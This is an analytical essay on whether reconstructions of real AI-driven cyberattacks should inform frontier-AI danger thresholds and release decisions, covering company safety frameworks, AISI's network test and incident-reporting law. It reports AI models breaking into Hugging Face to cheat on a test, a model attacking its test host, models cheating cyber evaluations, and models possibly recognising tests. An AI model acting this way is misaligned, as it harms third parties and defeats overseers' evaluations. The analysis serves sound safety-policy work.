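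The low rates of the newest Claude models are harder to trust because these models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercises were testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newest models may have become better behaved, or better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

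## Should a reconstruction change a danger threshold or a release decision?

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. If a model repeats a costly theft on a copy of the target, that could be a reason to declare that it has crossed a threshold, or to delay its release. The strength of that reason depends on what the threshold measures.

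### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards while the company is still developing it, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can do either of these things:

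- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help
- devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal

One reconstruction can't show that a model meets either description. It covers a single target, and many of the targets researchers have rebuilt were poorly protected. An agent that follows the thieves' route also hasn't devised a new strategy, although it may have had to find the route on its own. A long run of successes on well-defended targets, with no leaked answers, would be much better evidence.

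A model that reaches the Critical threshold can still be released to the public. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold. On 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning, the company released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections as significantly strengthened. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features.

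Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The others concern misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and AI that can automate research. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a Californian law. That framework rates models' abilities in tiers.

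The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't specify in advance which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It calls for a "strong argument" that the developer has contained the danger. Anthropic promises some protections whatever its competitors do, but describes the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry that it can't commit to following alone. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its tests and, "as appropriate", other evidence. A reconstruction could count as other evidence, but the policy doesn't mention real incidents or re-runs of them. An incident doesn't trigger a new assessment either. Outside the regular schedule, Anthropic does a new assessment only when a model is significantly more capable, or significantly riskier, than those it has already analysed.

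Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over its skill at developing exploits, despite the lack of a cyber threshold. According to Cheng and colleagues, the company had measured that skill by having the model search for unknown flaws and write exploits for them, since no public exploit benchmark was hard enough. The 12 rebuilt thefts that Mythos Preview completed came a month later and put a dollar figure on the ability that had already led Anthropic to restrict the model.

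Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, bases its cyber threshold on uplift. A model crosses the threshold when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests to catch models nearing the threshold. Before releasing a model that has crossed it, the company must judge that the case for the model's safety is adequate. An agent robbing a copied contract by itself is only indirect evidence of uplift.

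The three companies' cyber thresholds neither mention nor rule out using real incidents or reconstructions as evidence or as a reason to retest a model. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on the company's own research and signals and, where appropriate, on outside experts, industry bodies and governments. Any of these sources could supply a reconstruction, but no rule sets how much weight it should get.

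Incidents can still affect company policy. Axios reported on 18 August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had changed several safety practices after the Astra finding and the break-in at Hugging Face, and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### An outside test of a Critical rating

The closest published example of outside evidence bearing on a threshold is a test on an invented network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest practice network. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network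 follows many of the practices security experts recommend, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in.

| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition well, because the network was hardened and the models found routes nobody had planned. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its practice networks before.

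The conditions favoured the models, though. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result shows a big jump in ability but doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company.

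Of these conditions, the setup error raises the most doubt about the Critical rating, which depends on the target being hardened. Repeated runs can't correct for the error because it was present in all of them. The lack of defenders also matters, because a median run of more than 15 hours would have given an alert team plenty of time to notice the intrusion. AISI acknowledges in its trends report that its practice networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

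The first part of OpenAI's definition requires success against many real systems, which a test on one invented network can't show. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more relevant to this requirement because its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of attempts at easy challenges, 30% at medium ones and 39% at hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not measure difficulty well, but its improvement over Sol is clear in all three categories.

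OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months before AISI published its result, so the result supported that rating but did not cause it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch, when the findings could still have affected OpenAI's decision. OpenAI rated that model Critical too, but the published accounts don't show whether AISI's evidence contributed to the rating.

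### Did earlier tests predict the Hugging Face break-in?

An incident can also show that evaluations missed something, if a model does something in the real world that its test scores suggested it could not do. On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI identified its own models as the cause of the Hugging Face break-in, Barry examined whether this had happened. The attack had used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems.

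Barry found that earlier results had pointed to this level of ability. AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, in attacks it estimated would take human experts several working days. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Both models scored far above the previous trend on Epoch AI's index of exploit skills. The behaviour also had a small precedent. When AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, the model tried to break into the system running the test and set off a security alert.

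*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* (abstatisticalconsulting), a follow-up post by the Epoch article's author, again concludes that the break-in required no jump beyond the abilities already known from Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The conclusion about what the models could do is reasonable. All the evidence predates the incident, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit. But Barry selected the evidence afterwards, knowing which abilities the attack had required, and a forecast published in advance would have been a stricter check. Barry also separates ability from the decision to attack. The benchmarks gave good reason to expect the models could break into a company, but much less reason to expect they would do it to cheat on a test.

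GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, even though it had earlier taken part in a successful attack on a real company, Hugging Face. The results are compatible because the targets were different and, according to OpenAI, an unreleased research prototype did most of the work in the attack. But someone who had seen only the Zero Energy score might have thought Sol much less dangerous than it was, so testers shouldn't infer too much from failure on a hard test.

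Barry's question suggests a sensible way to decide when an incident warrants new tests. If the model's earlier results already showed the ability, repeating the attack adds little to the rating, and the developer would do better to ask why its safeguards failed. If the earlier results suggested the model couldn't have done it, a reconstruction is worth the effort because it could help show whether the tests underestimated the model or something unusual about the target made the attack easy.

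### The case for using reconstructions

The main advantage of a reconstruction is that the target was real. Benchmark designers decide which flaws to include and how hard they are to reach, and AISI's earlier networks had deliberate weak paths for the models to find. Zero Energy had none, but its designers still decided what was on the network. A contract that somebody robbed contains whatever mistakes its programmers made, along with all the code that was irrelevant to the theft.

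Reconstructions also make the harm easier to measure, at least for smart contracts. Safety frameworks rely on words such as "severe" and "catastrophic", and it can be hard to tell whether a high benchmark score means either. A sum of money, such as the $35 million that Mythos Preview took from its 12 copied contracts, at least shows the kind of loss involved.

A success also sets a lower bound on ability, however poor the scaffold was and however little the testers spent.

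Real attacks also provide new test cases as models outgrow the old ones. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and the first Astra model to try it succeeded. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". New thefts occur without any effort from testers, but they won't replace purpose-built tests, because usable cases are scarce and a new theft isn't necessarily difficult.

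### The case against

A reconstruction comes too late for the original victim, but it can still help protect others with the same kind of flaw. It can also come too late to inform a release decision. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. In July, Barry cited estimates that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had cyber abilities between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had come out four to seven months before GLM-5.2. If researchers need half a year to rebuild a company's network, other developers may have released comparable models by the time they finish. This delay is less of a problem for smart contracts, which can be copied quickly.

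Each reconstruction also covers just one target. A model might be good at the trick that one theft required and poor at most others. Thresholds such as OpenAI's are about general ability, so a decision based on a single famous case could easily be wrong. The reconstructed cases are a biased sample of attacks, since most are thefts from smart contracts.

Evidence about attacks on company networks depends on the victim's cooperation. Only OpenAI and Hugging Face had the records needed to reconstruct the July break-in in detail. OpenAI reconstructed what its agents had done and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. This work is useful, but a developer that controls the records can influence what outsiders can test. Victims may also not want to disclose embarrassing weaknesses. If a threshold depended on reconstructions, a company could avoid unwelcome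 evidence by withholding what testers needed.

Reconstructions also provide little evidence about uplift, which Google DeepMind's threshold depends on. Uplift matters in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework too, which defines the risk of cyber offence partly as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

Anthropic makes a similar point about timing in its draft framework for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in very widely used software. SecurityBrief UK reports Anthropic's reasoning that a model that found the flaw before then would have been a major gain for attackers, but that finding it now would add nothing because ordinary scanners and existing models can already do so. A re-run of an attack that used Log4Shell could therefore succeed every time without showing that the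 model makes anyone more dangerous today.

These objections are good reasons not to make reconstructions the deciding test, but weaker reasons to ignore reconstructions altogether. Tests such as FrontierCyber can assess models on many real products before anyone is harmed, so they are a better basis for a rating. Reconstructions are most useful as a check on those tests, particularly when an incident involves an ability that the tests missed.

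### Why success should count for more than failure

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is above its cyber threshold. A model above the threshold would succeed in a particular reconstruction 60% of the time, because the test doesn't bring out everything it can do. How much the result should change the developer's estimate then depends on how often a model *below* the threshold would succeed:

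| Success rate of a model below the threshold | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 15% |
| 40% | 39% | 22% |

These figures are invented, but they follow from Bayes' rule. In the first row, the attack is hard and the agent gets no help. A success raises the estimate by 54 percentage points, while a failure lowers it by 15. In the second row, the testers have pointed the agent at the faulty file, or the attack was easy. A success then raises the estimate by 9 points and is no more informative than a failure.

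A developer should give success more weight only after checking that the agent didn't find a leaked answer, get more help than the attackers had, or cheat the scoring. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AISI found in July 2026 that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, at rates between 8% and 14%.

A clean success on a difficult target should lead to wider tests and, if the model also succeeds in those, to a higher rating. A failure shouldn't lower a rating by itself, but it is more informative when the testers have tried as hard as a real attacker would. Anthropic adopted a similar standard in the 2024 version of its policy, which called for testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. If a model fails on many varied targets under those conditions, the developer has fairly good reason to think it is below the danger threshold.

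Releasing a dangerous model is also harder to undo than restricting a harmless one. A developer that restricts a harmless model loses revenue and keeps a useful tool from people who defend networks, but it can lift the restriction later. If it publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it can't take them back. The difference is smaller for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw access. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger evidence of safety before an open-weight release.

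### Safeguards off and safeguards on

Testers switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do and leave them on to measure what an ordinary user can get it to do. GPT-5.3-Codex's refusals in Forescout's exercises showed that a low score with safeguards on isn't evidence of low ability.

In OpenAI's framework, the Critical rating is based on a model's ability. When the company decides whether to release a model, it considers how likely severe harm would be with its safeguards in place, so GPT-6 Astra could be both Critical and available to the public. AISI's Zero Energy result supports the rating, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the public version's safeguards are good enough.

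Results with safeguards off are relevant to real risks because models do sometimes run without them. The models that broke into Hugging Face lacked the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, because the company was testing their abilities. Anthropic's policy considers that outsiders could misuse a model either through its products or by stealing its weights. Results with safeguards off are more relevant to theft, since a thief could run the model on their own machines. They also matter for open-weight releases, since the developer can't control what users do to a model they have downloaded.

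A reconstruction with safeguards on is more relevant to a release decision, but only if the testers try as hard to get past refusals as real attackers would. If they give up after the first refusal, the result applies only to attackers who would do the same. A fair test should also measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work, which OpenAI warned might happen with Astra. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing every request related to security.

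Testers learn the most by running an agent both with and without safeguards. If it steals funds from a copied contract with safeguards off but consistently fails with them on, the safeguards probably made the difference, provided the testers kept everything else the same. If it succeeds both times, the developer has a much stronger reason to delay the release, particularly if the models already available can't do the same.

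### Could incident reports supply the cases?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic, which endorsed the law, explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before they deploy powerful new models. The incident reports could alert officials to an incident worth rebuilding, but the reporting duty doesn't require developers to give outside researchers what they need for a test.

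The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to a regulator, the EU's AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is based on the Act, describes how providers can meet that duty.

In the US, Congress had not passed any of the major proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes one draft bill, dated 13 July, that would require reports of a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, and a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring. The bill would have produced few cases for reconstruction. Mythos Preview's simulated thefts from all 12 contracts totalled about a third of the $100 million minimum for a single event.

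The draft also covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the incidents most useful to study. The Hugging Face break-in and Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project both began during tests. A developer could argue that both were exempt, although the people affected had no part in either test. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in three days after the date of the draft, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of that case.

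The Californian and European duties fall on AI developers, which may not know that a criminal used their model. A robbed exchange or hacked company knows much more about the target, but the duties don't apply to it unless it also develops frontier models. The reports will therefore mostly concern incidents in which somebody has already established that an AI system was involved. Re-running those incidents can help explain why the system acted, as AISI's study of Mythos 5 did. Thefts in which nobody knows whether the attackers used AI will mostly go unreported under these rules. Researchers who want to know whether a model could have carried out those thefts will still depend on blockchain archives and on victims who choose to share their records.
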